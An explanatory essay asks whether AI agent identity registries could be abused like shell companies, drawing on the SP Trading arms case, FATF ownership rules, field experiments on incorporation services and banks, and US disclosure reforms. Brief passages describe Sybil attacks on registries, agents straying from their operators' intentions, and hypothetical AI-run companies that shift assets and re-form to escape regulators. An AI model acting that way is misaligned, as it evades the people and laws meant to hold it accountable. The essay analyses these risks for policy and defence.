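# Could AI agent identity registries be abused the way shell companies are?

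## What do shell companies and agent identity registries have in common?

A shell company has no real business of its own. People set one up to hold assets or move money, and some do it so that the company's name appears on documents instead of theirs. Agent identity registries are much newer. They assign identifiers to AI agents, which are AI systems that buy things, sign up for services or make payments with little supervision of each step. Anyone who encounters an agent can look up what its operator has claimed about it, or what someone has verified.

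Shell companies and agent identity registries share a weak point. A stranger finds a name in a record, sees that the entry is in order, and deals with whoever is behind it. The safety of doing so depends on someone else having checked that the name belongs to a living person, and the stranger usually cannot repeat that check. For companies, it has often failed, and one well-documented case shows how.

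### How a company hides a person

In December 2009 a cargo plane flying from North Korea to Iran stopped in Bangkok to refuel. Its papers listed oil-drilling equipment, but police found some 30 tonnes of explosives, rocket-propelled grenades and missile parts, according to *Inside the shell*, an account from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The shipment breached United Nations sanctions. SP Trading, a New Zealand company less than five months old, had leased the plane.

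*The exposed nominee* (Woods, 2010) describes the public records of SP Trading, a New Zealand company whose entry was complete. SP Trading had one director. Its 100 shares belonged to another New Zealand company, VicAm (Auckland), whose own director had an address in Vanuatu and was also a director of 280 other companies. The ownership records ended with VicAm's shareholder, GT Group, a business that formed companies for customers and had sold SP Trading.

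The director was a fast-food worker married to an accountant who worked for the family behind GT Group. She told reporters that she got about NZ$20 for each directorship. ICIJ counts at least 50 others, and Woods counts 78.

GT Group said that a British firm had ordered SP Trading and that nobody at GT Group knew what the company did. One of the family told Barron's that GT Group was "a service provider, not a detective agency". Its statement did not identify the British firm or the people who controlled SP Trading. ICIJ reports that the authorities accepted that GT Group had broken no law. But by June 2010 the director faced 76 charges of giving false statements to the Companies Office, according to *Arms trading company director faces 76 charges* (Baldwin, 2010). Four months later, nobody had yet held the people who arranged the shipment to account, according to Oxfam's *Brokers Without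 Borders* (2010).

The person nobody could find is called the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company, whatever name is on the papers. The definition comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the standards against money laundering. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) specifies that only a human being can be a beneficial owner. A nominee is a person or company that appears as owner or director on behalf of someone else. Many nominees are harmless, such as the director whom a large investor appoints to a company's board. But in what FATF calls a "signature for sale", the nominee knows nothing of the business, and a private power of attorney hands control back to the real owner. Some nominees also sign an undated letter of resignation in advance, so that the owner can dismiss them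 at any time, even retroactively.

GT Group was an incorporation service, a firm that forms and sells companies for customers. Such firms may also stock shelf companies, which they form in advance and leave dormant, so a customer can buy a company that was formed before they wanted one. The GT Group case lacked a customer check, the duty to establish who a customer really is (also called "know your customer", or KYC). Woods notes that New Zealand did not then require even banks to identify the beneficial owner of a corporate customer. FATF's standards also place the duty on incorporation services, and researchers have since run field experiments to test whether these services carry it out. The company register is no substitute for this check, since a number of registries, FATF warns, simply store what companies send them.

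SP Trading can be compared with the 106 cases of hidden ownership in *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), by FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. Shell companies were a key feature of the schemes, and a large majority involved nominees. Most also involved a professional intermediary, most commonly one providing incorporation services. The analysts judged only about half of these professionals complicit and the rest unwitting or negligent, so a scheme can work without a complicit intermediary. Only four intermediaries had spotted and reported anything suspicious. These cases all came to the authorities' notice, so they are a fair guide to how shell companies are abused, but not to what share of them are.

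### Why anyone would ask who sent an agent

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes an agent as "software you give a job to in plain English". The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Shops, banks and councils have always assumed that whoever is logged in to their websites is the one pressing the buttons, but now it may be an agent. Websites' current bot defences can detect unusually busy traffic, but not whether a real customer asked the software to cancel a contract.

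What the other side wants to know depends on its business. A merchant wants to know who will pay if the order is a mistake. A bank needs to know whether its customer authorised the transfer and whether the law allows it to serve that customer. A website operator may only want to tell a welcome visitor from an attack. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) puts liability first among the reasons for identifying agents and adds that, for some purposes, a service may not need to identify the agent.

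A registry can help only with agents that identify themselves, and many will not. Loosemore points out that an agent working inside its user's browser may look exactly like the user. Loosemore therefore recommends spending caps and fresh confirmations that apply whether or not an agent carries a credential (a digitally signed statement about who operates it or what it may do).

### Five links from an act to a person

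Shell companies and agent registries depend on the same chain connecting an act to a person who can be held responsible for it. The chain runs from the act to the signing key, the registry entry, the company and finally the natural person.

Suppose an agent orders a thousand phones. The agent's software holds a private key, a long secret number, and uses it to compute a signature over the text of the order. The merchant has the matching public key, which anyone may know, and can confirm with it that whoever made the signature held the private key and that nobody has altered the order since. So the act leads to the key. (It does not follow that the principal wanted the phones, or that a thief has not copied the key.)

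The registry publishes which public key belongs to which agent, so the key leads to the registry entry. The Agent Name Service, an open specification still in draft, is one example. According to its *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, a successful check establishes that the agent's identity is bound to an internet domain, that its registration is current and that the other party holds the right key. This information is useful, but almost anyone can rent a domain.

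A company can sign a credential declaring that an agent in the registry is its own, but somebody must first have checked that the company exists and that the signature belongs to it. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) summarizes this as "No KYA without KYB", meaning that you can't know your agent without knowing your business. The closest thing to a worldwide business identifier is the legal entity identifier, whose record gives a company's name, address, registration and parent companies. Birch counts just over three million of these identifiers, compared with more than 625 million businesses in one commercial database.

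Signatures cannot show which natural person controls a company. A nominee can hold a genuine key and sign with it while somebody else decides what to sign. Evidence of that control lies in private contracts, family ties and bank accounts, which an investigator may or may not uncover.

Woods reports that the charter papers for the SP Trading flight carried what looked like a company stamp and an illegible signature. If SP Trading had booked the plane through a registered AI agent, the airline could instead have had proof that the order came from a particular key, that the key belonged to a registry entry, and that the entry belonged to a company in good standing. Every statement in that proof would have been true, but the company's director would still have been a fast-food worker paid NZ$20 per directorship.

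*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin identity" for the tie between an AI's act and some human principal, and compares it to the know-your-customer rules of finance. The paper proposes a new kind of company for AIs to run. Each of the company's acts would carry a digital certificate, and the law would require identifiable human owners, so that any act could be traced to them. That tracing relies on the owners on record being the real ones, and FATF's evaluations give reason to doubt that they would be. Only 9% of countries met its test of effectiveness in preventing the misuse of companies, the lowest score on any of its measures.

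### The question and the three harms

Agent identity registries might be abused the way shell companies are if they both issue identities in bulk and accept a company as the accountable party.

To see why the combination matters, take the Sybil attack, in which one operator poses as many independent parties by holding many identities. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent with no track record registers a crowd of identities that vouch for it, and a cautious counterparty is taken in by the manufactured reputation. The remedy on offer is principal binding, a verified link from each agent's identity to an accountable principal. Fifty endorsements that lead back to one principal then count for nothing. This works as long as principals are hard to multiply, and the proposal has humans in mind, with at most one root credential each. Let companies stand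 in for the humans and the remedy weakens badly. Fifty thin companies, each with little capital, no staff and a weakly verified owner, make fifty principals. (A thin company has nothing to do with "thin identity", despite the adjective.)

Operators can duplicate an agent at almost no cost, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that no current standard guarantees that seemingly distinct agents are actually distinct. Registries also vary widely in what they verify. *AgentValve* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard whose contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Registries built to this standard are at the permissive end, and nobody needs permission to register with them.

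Unlike a shell company, a registry entry is not a legal person, so it cannot own a bank account or shield anyone from a lawsuit. But an agent's identity might give a shell company speed, numbers and the appearance of having passed a check.

This could lead to three separate harms. The first is fraud, where the victim is the relying party, meaning whoever decides to deal with an agent because of its registered identity. For example, a merchant might ship an order of phones and then discover that the company behind the order is empty. People already use hidden ownership to commit fraud without AI. *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes*, published by the US Government Accountability Office in October 2026, describes fraudsters who disguise who owns a company to obtain federal funding they otherwise could not get.

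Sanctions evasion can happen without costing the relying party any money. The relying party is paid, but by someone the law forbids it to deal with, and searching the sanctions lists for the shell company's name turns up nothing. SP Trading's lease was priced in US dollars. The company banked in Estonia, and Deutsche Bank cleared the transaction.

Autonomous activity with no one answerable is different because there may be no hidden person to find. An agent may do something unlawful that nobody asked for, and its correctly identified owner may neither have known about it nor been able to stop it. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, has warned of a similar risk inside banks, where agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in, GMA Network reported. A flawless check on owners would help greatly against fraud and sanctions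 evasion, but here it would identify a person without settling whether that person should be held liable. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that where accountability cannot be achieved, rules can only relocate it, for instance by making some human liable regardless of fault, or contain the problem by restricting where such systems run.

### Who has raised the worry, and what registries are for

Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against tax havens, asked in May 2025 who the beneficial owner is when an AI controls a company, and worked through cases ranging from a human with an AI-forged identity to an AI that forms the company itself. That August, Knobel's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), published in ACAMS Today, went further, arguing that an AI agent could create hundreds of companies, all with limited liability, and that no prison sentence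 would deter it. The article describes itself as exploratory and the problem as science fiction. Its modest remedy is to require at least one human, who is verified when the company is formed and again whenever it changes hands.

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute make the newest version of the argument, which Markovic (2026) summarises in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. They imagine thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands. When a regulator pursues one, the group moves its assets to sister companies and forms new ones to hold them. One of their proposed remedies is a national registry of AI agents, with identifiers like licence plates that tie each agent to a human supervisor. They concede that they do not know how to stop people from taking money to act as the supervisor. Such a person would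 in effect be a nominee, so the registry would have the same weakness as company registration.

The people who build and promote registries have more everyday aims. According to *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026), the foundation behind the legal entity identifier wants a merchant or bank to be able to see who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. Sine (2026), a GoDaddy executive, argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that the internet already has the blueprint for a solution. GoDaddy sells domain names and contributed to the Agent Name Service, so it has a stake in the answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the technical standards are mature but that no widely trusted issuer of agent identities exists. It proposes a registry that would refuse any entry whose ownership is ambiguous and would trace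 each one to a national or accredited digital identity.

That would strengthen the last link but reduce users' privacy. People use agents to look for a new job without their employer finding out, or to manage an illness. Flanagan worries that services could combine the information they exchange to establish trust in an agent and work out what its user is doing across all of them. A registry can therefore have a legitimate reason to keep a person's name out of public view.

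## Do incorporation services check who their customers are?

A New Zealand court convicted SP Trading's director on 74 counts of giving a false address, then discharged her once it was clear that she knew of no other crime. GT Group continued under a different name. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe this outcome and ask whether GT Group was typical. The answer matters to any agent registry that accepts a company as the accountable party.

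The three political scientists posed as customers, since few incorporation services would admit to breaking the rules if asked. Between 2010 and 2012 they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 services around the world. Each email asked for a confidential company and a list of the documents the service would need. In 22% of the replies, the service did not ask for photo identification, and in 48% it did not ask for a certified copy. Most of the emails got no reply, though, and the study's conclusions depend a good deal on how one interprets that.

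### How the experiment worked

No official list of incorporation services exists, because in many countries anybody may form and sell companies. For *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022), Findley, Gullo and colleagues therefore searched Google for phrases such as "company formation" for every country. They found 1,785 services in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), 505 in offshore financial centres and 1,039 in developing countries.

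The customers were 21 invented consultants, each with a male name common in the country he claimed to come from. They all gave the same ordinary reasons for wanting a company: lower taxes, limited liability and privacy. The researchers took these reasons from interviews with incorporation services and from industry conferences. They sent the emails through proxy servers to hide that they were writing from the United States. If a service didn't reply within about a week, they sent a follow-up, and they waited at least three months before making a new approach to the same service.

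*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a control email, or "placebo". In it, a consultant from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand, explains that his firm is growing, that taxes at home are rising and that he and his two associates value confidentiality. He asks what paperwork the incorporation service needs and what it charges. The request breaks no rules, because a service may offer a customer privacy as long as the service itself finds out who he is.

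The other emails, which the researchers call treatments, changed something about the customer or added a sentence or two. Some consultants mentioned that FATF's rules require identification. Others added that breaking the rules could bring legal penalties, or that "as reputable businessmen" both sides would want to do the right thing. Some offered to pay a premium for confidentiality. The customer who posed a corruption risk came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. The customer who posed a terrorism risk came from one of four countries associated with terrorism and claimed to work in Saudi Arabia for an Islamic charity. Some services in the United States received an email that falsely named the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, as the enforcer of the disclosure rules.

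Each service received an email chosen at random. With hundreds of services in each group, every group should contain about the same mix of careful and careless firms. If one group replies differently from another, the difference is probably due to the email rather than the firms.

The researchers sorted the results into five outcomes, judging compliance against FATF's international standard. A service complied if it asked for certified or notarised photo identification, usually the picture page of a passport. It partly complied if it asked for photo identification but would accept an ordinary copy, and failed to comply if it would form the company without any photo identification. The other two outcomes were refusal and no reply. Many countries did not regulate incorporation services, so a service could fail this test, as GT Group presumably would have, without breaking any local law.

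The team published its results in several publications, and the samples differ. The book covers 7,456 emails to 3,771 services in 181 countries, while Findley and colleagues' original report, also called *Global Shell Games*, counts 182 countries. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2013, in International Organization) covers 1,264 firms and four of the treatments. A 2015 article in the American Journal of Political Science deals mainly with terrorism, corruption, the premium and the IRS. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, puts that article's sample at more than 3,500 emails to services in 178 countries. Allred and colleagues, in the Journal of International Business Studies, use 1,639 firms in 176 countries and concentrate on how countries differ. They give the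 number of emails as 2,161 in one place and 2,280 in another. The same small team produced all these publications from one research programme, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### How hard is it to find a careless service?

Findley and colleagues (2022) counted 7,146 approaches to incorporation services in the first round. Services ignored 4,365 of them and refused 747. They asked for photo identification in 1,418 cases, and wanted it certified in slightly under half of those. In the remaining 616, they were willing to form a company without checking the customer's identity.

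Those 616 offers are 9% of all approaches, 22% of replies, and 30% of the cases in which a service was willing to do business. The 30% describes the habits of services that sell to strangers abroad. The 9% is more useful to somebody who wants to hide, because it shows how much effort hiding takes.

Findley and colleagues convert the rate of non-compliance into what they call the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of services a customer must approach before one offers to set up a company without asking for identification. The count is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 5% gives a count of 20. In the first round it was about 11. The measure favours the industry because it treats silence, refusal and requests for an uncertified passport copy as cases where the rules worked.

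A buyer can easily send more than eleven emails. If each approach has an independent 8.7% chance of success, the chance that 30 approaches all fail is 0.913^30, or about 6.5%, so a buyer who sends 30 emails has about a 93% chance of at least one offer. He needs only one careless service, so raising the average standard does little to stop him unless the worst services also improve.

Allred and colleagues give a more alarming estimate, that a criminal would succeed within four attempts on average, because they count services that accept an uncertified copy as offering an untraceable company. That seems too strong. A customer can forge a passport scan, but many people would send a real one, which would give an investigator a name to start from.

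### Did riskier customers face stricter checks?

FATF expects services to look harder at riskier customers. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a research brief on the experiment, gives the replies to the main emails. The percentages below are shares of all emails sent. (The American rows fall slightly short of 100%.)

| Email | Sent | No photo ID | Uncertified ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
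|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside the US** | | | | | | |
| Control | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| FATF rules cited | 391 | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Premium | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
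| **In the US** | | | | | | |
| Control | 829 | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| FATF rules cited | 549 | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 11.3% | 76.0% |
| IRS | 553 | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 79.9% |
| Corruption risk | 533 | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 78.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 557 | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 82.2% |

Terrorism risk had the clearest effect. Outside the United States, it cut offers without identification from 8.7% to 5.4%. If we treat each email as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that fall is about 0.6 to 6 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be small. In the United States the fall was a little larger, with an interval of roughly 2.5 to 8 points. Still, a customer with an obviously alarming profile would need only 18 or 19 approaches, on average, to find a willing service outside the United States.

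Services also didn't check more carefully when the customer looked like a terrorism risk. They were no more likely to ask for certified identification, but the share of emails left unanswered rose by 13 points. Services that were wary of the customer mostly didn't reply, and those willing to proceed asked for much the same documents as they otherwise would.

When the customer looked corrupt, the share of firms that did not reply rose by almost 9 points, yet the share offering to incorporate without identification did not fall. In their book, Findley and colleagues suspect collusion. They suggest that firms inclined to follow the rules drop out when the customer looks corrupt, while careless ones are undeterred or even encouraged. The pattern fits that explanation, but the evidence is weak, because the interval for the change in requests for certified identification, based on the counts above,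 runs from a fall of about 8 points to a very slight rise.

There was also little sign that many services would waive identification for extra money. Offering a premium lowered requests for certified identification by nearly 5 percentage points (interval about 0.5 to 9), which the study reports as a fall in compliance. But offers to incorporate a company without identification also fell, if anything.

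Results for the other treatments depend on the sample. In the 2013 article, Findley and colleagues found that warning firms about penalties made them significantly less likely to reply and to comply. In the book, the fall in compliance appears only in some analyses. Posing as an American significantly lowered compliance in the book but had no significant effect in the 2013 article. The appeal to good conduct may have made matters slightly worse. These results are the least reliable because, with ten treatments and five possible outcomes, a few differences will look significant by chance.

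Citing FATF's rules did not significantly raise requests for certified identification in any of the publications. It did change other replies. Allred and colleagues found that silence rose from 51% to 65% in developing countries, while in tax havens the share of emails that brought a request for an uncertified copy rose from 16% to 25%. Ignorance of the rules may still be part of the problem, since roughly 70% of firms in a follow-up survey that Allred and colleagues mention were unaware of the global standards. The test is also flawed. In the emails that Allred and colleagues reproduce, the customer cites the rule and then adds that he would rather not give detailed personal information, a request that the control email does not contain. The treatment therefore combines a reminder of the law with an invitation to break it, and the effects of the two may have cancelled out.

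The IRS email reduced the rate at which American services offered to form a company without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%, a drop of 3.5 points (interval about 0.4 to 6.6). Again, the services did not start checking. Only two of the 553 emails that mentioned the IRS brought a request for certified identification, while the share that got no reply rose by 7 points. Naming a tax authority that American firms had reason to fear seems to have had more effect than citing an intergovernmental body in Paris, even though the claim was false.

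### Tax havens did better than rich countries

Tax havens are places with low or no taxes, little transparency and many companies that do no real business there. Allred and colleagues found that incorporation services in tax havens were the best at checking who their customers are, though most people would expect them to be the worst. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had randomly assigned the emails separately within each group of countries.

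| Share of emails | Tax havens | OECD | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 33.5% | 46.6% | 55.5% |
| Service asked for certified photo ID | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| Service asked for no photo ID | 4.8% | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| Service asked for no photo ID or only an uncertified copy | 23.6% | 27.4% | 24.7% |

Services in tax havens were nearly three times as likely as those in OECD countries to ask for certified identification. Findley and colleagues also use the larger pool of services to calculate the Dodgy Shopping Count, the average number of services a buyer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable shell company. The count was more than 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in OECD countries.

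The most likely explanation is international pressure. FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, consisted mostly of tax havens such as the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama. Small places that live partly from selling companies needed to get off the list, whereas nobody was in a position to blacklist the United States. Services in havens also responded more to the wording of the emails. When the customer mentioned penalties, their requests for certified identification fell from 40% to 24% and more of them did not reply. When he appealed to good conduct, refusals rose from 6% to 14%. Both results remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In OECD countries, none of these treatments made a significant difference.

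The last row of the table shows that a customer with a convincing forged passport scan, which would satisfy a service that asks for an uncertified copy, could succeed in about one approach in four in each of the three groups. Havens differ in that many more of their services insisted on certified documents, and far fewer asked for nothing.

Official ratings would not have revealed this pattern. FATF grades countries on how well they follow each of its recommendations, and Allred and colleagues compared those grades with how services in each country behaved. The grade for the recommendation on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation, and the grades for customer checks by banks and by incorporation services explained practically none. Sharman concludes in a guest post, also titled *Global Shell Games*, that policymakers "don't even seem to know where the real problems lie".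 In the 2022 paper, a broader index of each country's financial laws explained somewhat more, about 17% of the variation in 2010. A registry that wanted to accept companies only from "safe" countries would have had little basis for choosing them.

The United States was the most extreme case. The researchers made 2,996 approaches to American services and got no answer to 78% of them, probably because many of these firms serve only domestic customers. Of the 660 replies, 324 were refusals. In the other 336, the service was willing to sell, and in 274 of those (82%) it didn't require photo identification. By Zimmerman's count, only 9 of 1,722 American services asked for the certified documents that FATF's standard requires. Services in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were especially lax, and they are also the most likely to market companies to foreigners.

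Untraceable companies were not much easier to get in the United States than elsewhere. American services offered one in reply to 9% of emails, and services in other countries did so in reply to about 8%. But among services that agreed to sell a company, those in the United States usually did not ask for any photo identification, while those elsewhere usually asked for some kind.

### Would the sales have gone through?

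The researchers never completed a purchase. Once a service had listed its requirements, the consultant replied that his needs had been met and ended the exchange. A service might say by email that it requires nothing and then demand a passport before handing over the company, in which case the figures above would overstate the problem.

To argue that services' offers match what they would actually sell, Allred and colleagues rely on an earlier study by Sharman, which they describe briefly. Sharman followed up with 45 services to the final step and formed three companies, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. No service changed its requirements during the process. Services also told the team in interviews that surprising a customer with new demands would be bad for business, since they want all the paperwork at once so that they can close the sale quickly. This evidence makes a systematic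 gap between offers and sales unlikely. But 45 services are few compared with the 3,700 in the later study, and Sharman formed the three companies in his own name. A service might have refused at a later stage to deal with a customer whose name or payment looked suspicious.

Non-replies are harder to interpret. If every service that ignored an email did so because it was suspicious, the industry would look fairly responsible, since only 9% of approaches produced an offer without identification. If those services never answer foreigners, the better guide is the 22% of replies that made such an offer. To find out which was more likely, Allred and colleagues wrote again to every firm that had ignored them, asking only whether it was still in business and took international customers. Fewer than 5% answered, which suggests that most of the silent firms would not have replied to anybody.

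Most incorporation services check who their customers are, but not all do. The terrorism email was randomly assigned, so the extra 13 percentage points of non-response outside the United States must come from services that read it and chose not to reply. Some services therefore do screen customers by not answering them. This matters more for assessing the industry than for stopping a determined buyer, who will write to another firm whatever the reason for the silence.

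Allred and colleagues found the services through internet searches, wrote only in English and used no personal introductions. They suspect that this makes the industry look better than it is, since firms that keep out of sight are probably less scrupulous than those with a website. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A real criminal might also go through a lawyer or another go-between, whom a service would treat quite differently from a stranger with a webmail address. The experiment measures what an unknown person could get by email, which is close to the right measure for identities that operators can acquire remotely and in bulk.

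### Would a bank catch what the service missed?

A company needs a bank account to move money, and the bank has its own duty to find out who owns the company. This safeguard does not always work, since SP Trading had an account in Estonia. The team next tested the safeguard across the world.

The researchers used invented customers to test the incorporation services. They defended the deception by arguing that a reply took only five to ten minutes and that no other method would have produced honest answers. They set up real companies to test banks, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020) sets out the plan for the bank study, written before the results were in, and *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) reports the findings.

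The control companies came from Australia and New Zealand, and others came from Britain, Delaware, California, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption risk. Pakistan represented terrorism risk, through a trust and a company that the team was still trying to register after two years. Research assistants wrote under their own names to about 5,000 banks, three times each, and to about 7,000 intermediaries that arrange accounts. In some emails they cited the rules or the penalties for breaking them, and in some they insisted that the owner would not disclose his identity. The company's claimed business ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

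Banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. The 116 scholars whom the team asked to predict the results expected banks to react strongly to risk, but for the most part the banks did not. They refused more often when emails came from the Pakistani entities or demanded secrecy, but the banks that stayed interested did not scrutinise these customers more closely. Companies from the offshore centres faced slightly fewer proper identity checks than the control companies. The amount of money made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that banks knowingly take risks for profit. The intermediaries were even less sensitive to risk than the banks.

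The 2021 draft attributes this to "organizational scripts", meaning fixed routines that staff apply to every new customer. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the version due to appear in the American Journal of Political Science, says more cautiously that the results "may be consistent" with that explanation and that some also fit behavioural economics.

The banks' insensitivity to risk does not by itself show that they are a poor safeguard, since a bank that demanded a certified passport from the owner of every company would also be insensitive to risk, and nobody would call it lax. The more important finding is that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the real owner, so a representative's would do. Findley and colleagues point out that even the most thorough identity check is useless if the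 bank runs it on a nominee, and SP Trading's director could easily have passed one.

These are opening emails, and a bank may well ask harder questions before it opens an account. The team planned to open accounts and send money between them, but the draft reports results only from the correspondence. There is better evidence from the British financial regulator, which, according to the 2020 plan, found in 2011 that a third of the banks it surveyed had not established who really owned corporate accounts, even where the risk of money laundering was very high. Banks also bought 15,600 shell companies directly from Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers leak.

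Banks will stop some, perhaps most, of the companies that incorporation services let through, but a buyer can shop around for banks too. A company that exists only to stand behind an agent's registry entry might not need a bank account, and then the incorporation service's check would be the only one it faces.

### Ten years later

The original emails are more than fourteen years old. The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 new approaches, and the 2022 paper compares the two rounds.

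| Share of approaches | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No photo ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Uncertified photo ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |

The Dodgy Shopping Count fell from 11 to 10. Among services willing to sell, the share that did not require photo identification rose from about 30% to 40%.

Findley and colleagues rightly call their conclusions tentative. The fall in requests for certified identification is too large to be sampling error, but the two rounds did not cover the same firms. The second search for services was more thorough, some firms had closed (including Mossack Fonseca), and new ones had opened. A different mix of firms could produce a change of this size even if no individual service had changed its practices, so it would be rash to conclude that the industry got worse.

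The claim that checks improved is harder to defend. Governments had spent the decade tightening their rules on company ownership, but there was no sign of this in what services asked of a stranger in the second round of emails. The emails could not detect every kind of reform, however. Several countries had begun to make companies declare their owners to a public register, and whether a service asks for a passport does not show whether such a declaration is true.

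## Have ownership-disclosure reforms closed the gap?

Governments have mostly responded to shell companies by demanding to know who owns them. They can make companies record their beneficial owners, have someone verify those people's identities, and let outsiders see the record. Each measure stops some abuse, but a nominee with a real name and passport can get past all three. Since August 2026, companies formed in the United States have also been permanently exempt from federal requirements to record their beneficial owners.

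### What each tool can catch

When companies must record their owners, an owner who wants to stay hidden has to lie in writing. Prosecutors can often prove that lie more easily than the crime behind it. In the SP Trading case, all they could prove against the director was a false address. The records also let police search for a suspect's name and find every company that lists it.

An unverified ownership record is only a claim, and the definition of an owner also leaves gaps. According to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026), American law defines a beneficial owner as someone who holds at least 25% of a company or has "substantial control" over it. If five people each hold 20%, none of them qualifies by shareholding, and the company names an owner only if it acknowledges that someone has substantial control.

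Verifying identity catches invented people and makes stolen names harder to use, because somebody has to turn up with a matching passport and face. FATF's standard covers identity and also status, meaning whether the person is the beneficial owner. An app can check identity in minutes, but checking status may require contracts, bank records and interviews, and most of the reforms below barely address it.

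Opening the register to others lets more people check it. A bank can compare it with what a customer says, and a reporter can notice that one fast-food worker directs dozens of companies. But it also reduces privacy, since a blackmailer or an abusive former partner can look up what somebody owns.

### What Recommendation 24 asks

FATF tightened Recommendation 24, its rule on company ownership, in March 2022. Before that, a country could choose a single source of ownership information, such as the companies themselves or their banks (CFATF, FATF's Caribbean branch, *Revision to Recommendation 24, Part II*, 2024). Countries must now combine several sources. According to FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R24* (2022), they should require companies to hold adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about their owners, and make sure the authorities can get it in time. A public body must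 also hold the information in a register, unless the country has another mechanism that works as quickly.

Open Ownership, which campaigns for ownership registers, describes the revision in *FATF recommendation 24* as close to a requirement for central registers. The group doubts that any alternative could achieve what FATF wants. The standard does not require countries to make their registers public.

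Recommendation 24 also requires countries to prevent the misuse of nominees. Chambers' *Transparency, licensing or prohibition* sets out the options: make nominees disclose their role, license them, or ban them. Disclosure works only if nominees admit to being nominees. Licensing gives a regulator a list of professionals to inspect, but somebody who signs papers for a friend's employer is unlikely to apply for a licence.

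FATF reports that countries using several sources of ownership information were better at preventing the misuse of companies. But this finding comes from FATF's own evaluations, and countries that run several systems probably differ in other ways from those that don't.

FATF upgraded the United States from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant" on Recommendation 24 in March 2024 (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). The main change was a new federal law, most of which the Treasury had stopped enforcing within a year of the upgrade.

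### The United States starts asking, then stops

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. The public could not search the database, which was reserved for law enforcement and other authorised users.

FinCEN's first rule covered about 32.6 million companies. *Corporate Transparency* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, lists 23 exempt categories, including banks, insurers and other companies that were already regulated. The rule also exempted large operating companies, defined as those with more than 20 full-time employees, a US office and over $5 million in annual receipts. It therefore applied mostly to small companies, including those with no staff and little business, whose ownership was unlikely to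 appear in any other federal record.

Reporting began on 1 January 2024, and lawsuits followed almost immediately. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes what happened next. Two federal courts in Texas issued nationwide orders that disrupted reporting. The Supreme Court lifted one in January 2025, and the other court suspended its order on 18 February, so the duty to report resumed. Twelve days later, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American citizens or companies. An interim rule formally exempted them in late March, and a final rule announced on 11 August 2026 made the exemption permanent.

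Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report. GAO estimates that there are about 20,000 of them, or 0.06% of the companies the original rule covered. They can leave out any owner who is a "US person".

The exemption depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. GAO notes that foreigners can generally form an American company the same way residents do. A foreign arms dealer who forms a company in Wyoming therefore has nothing to report to FinCEN, though he would have to report if he registered a company from his own country there instead.

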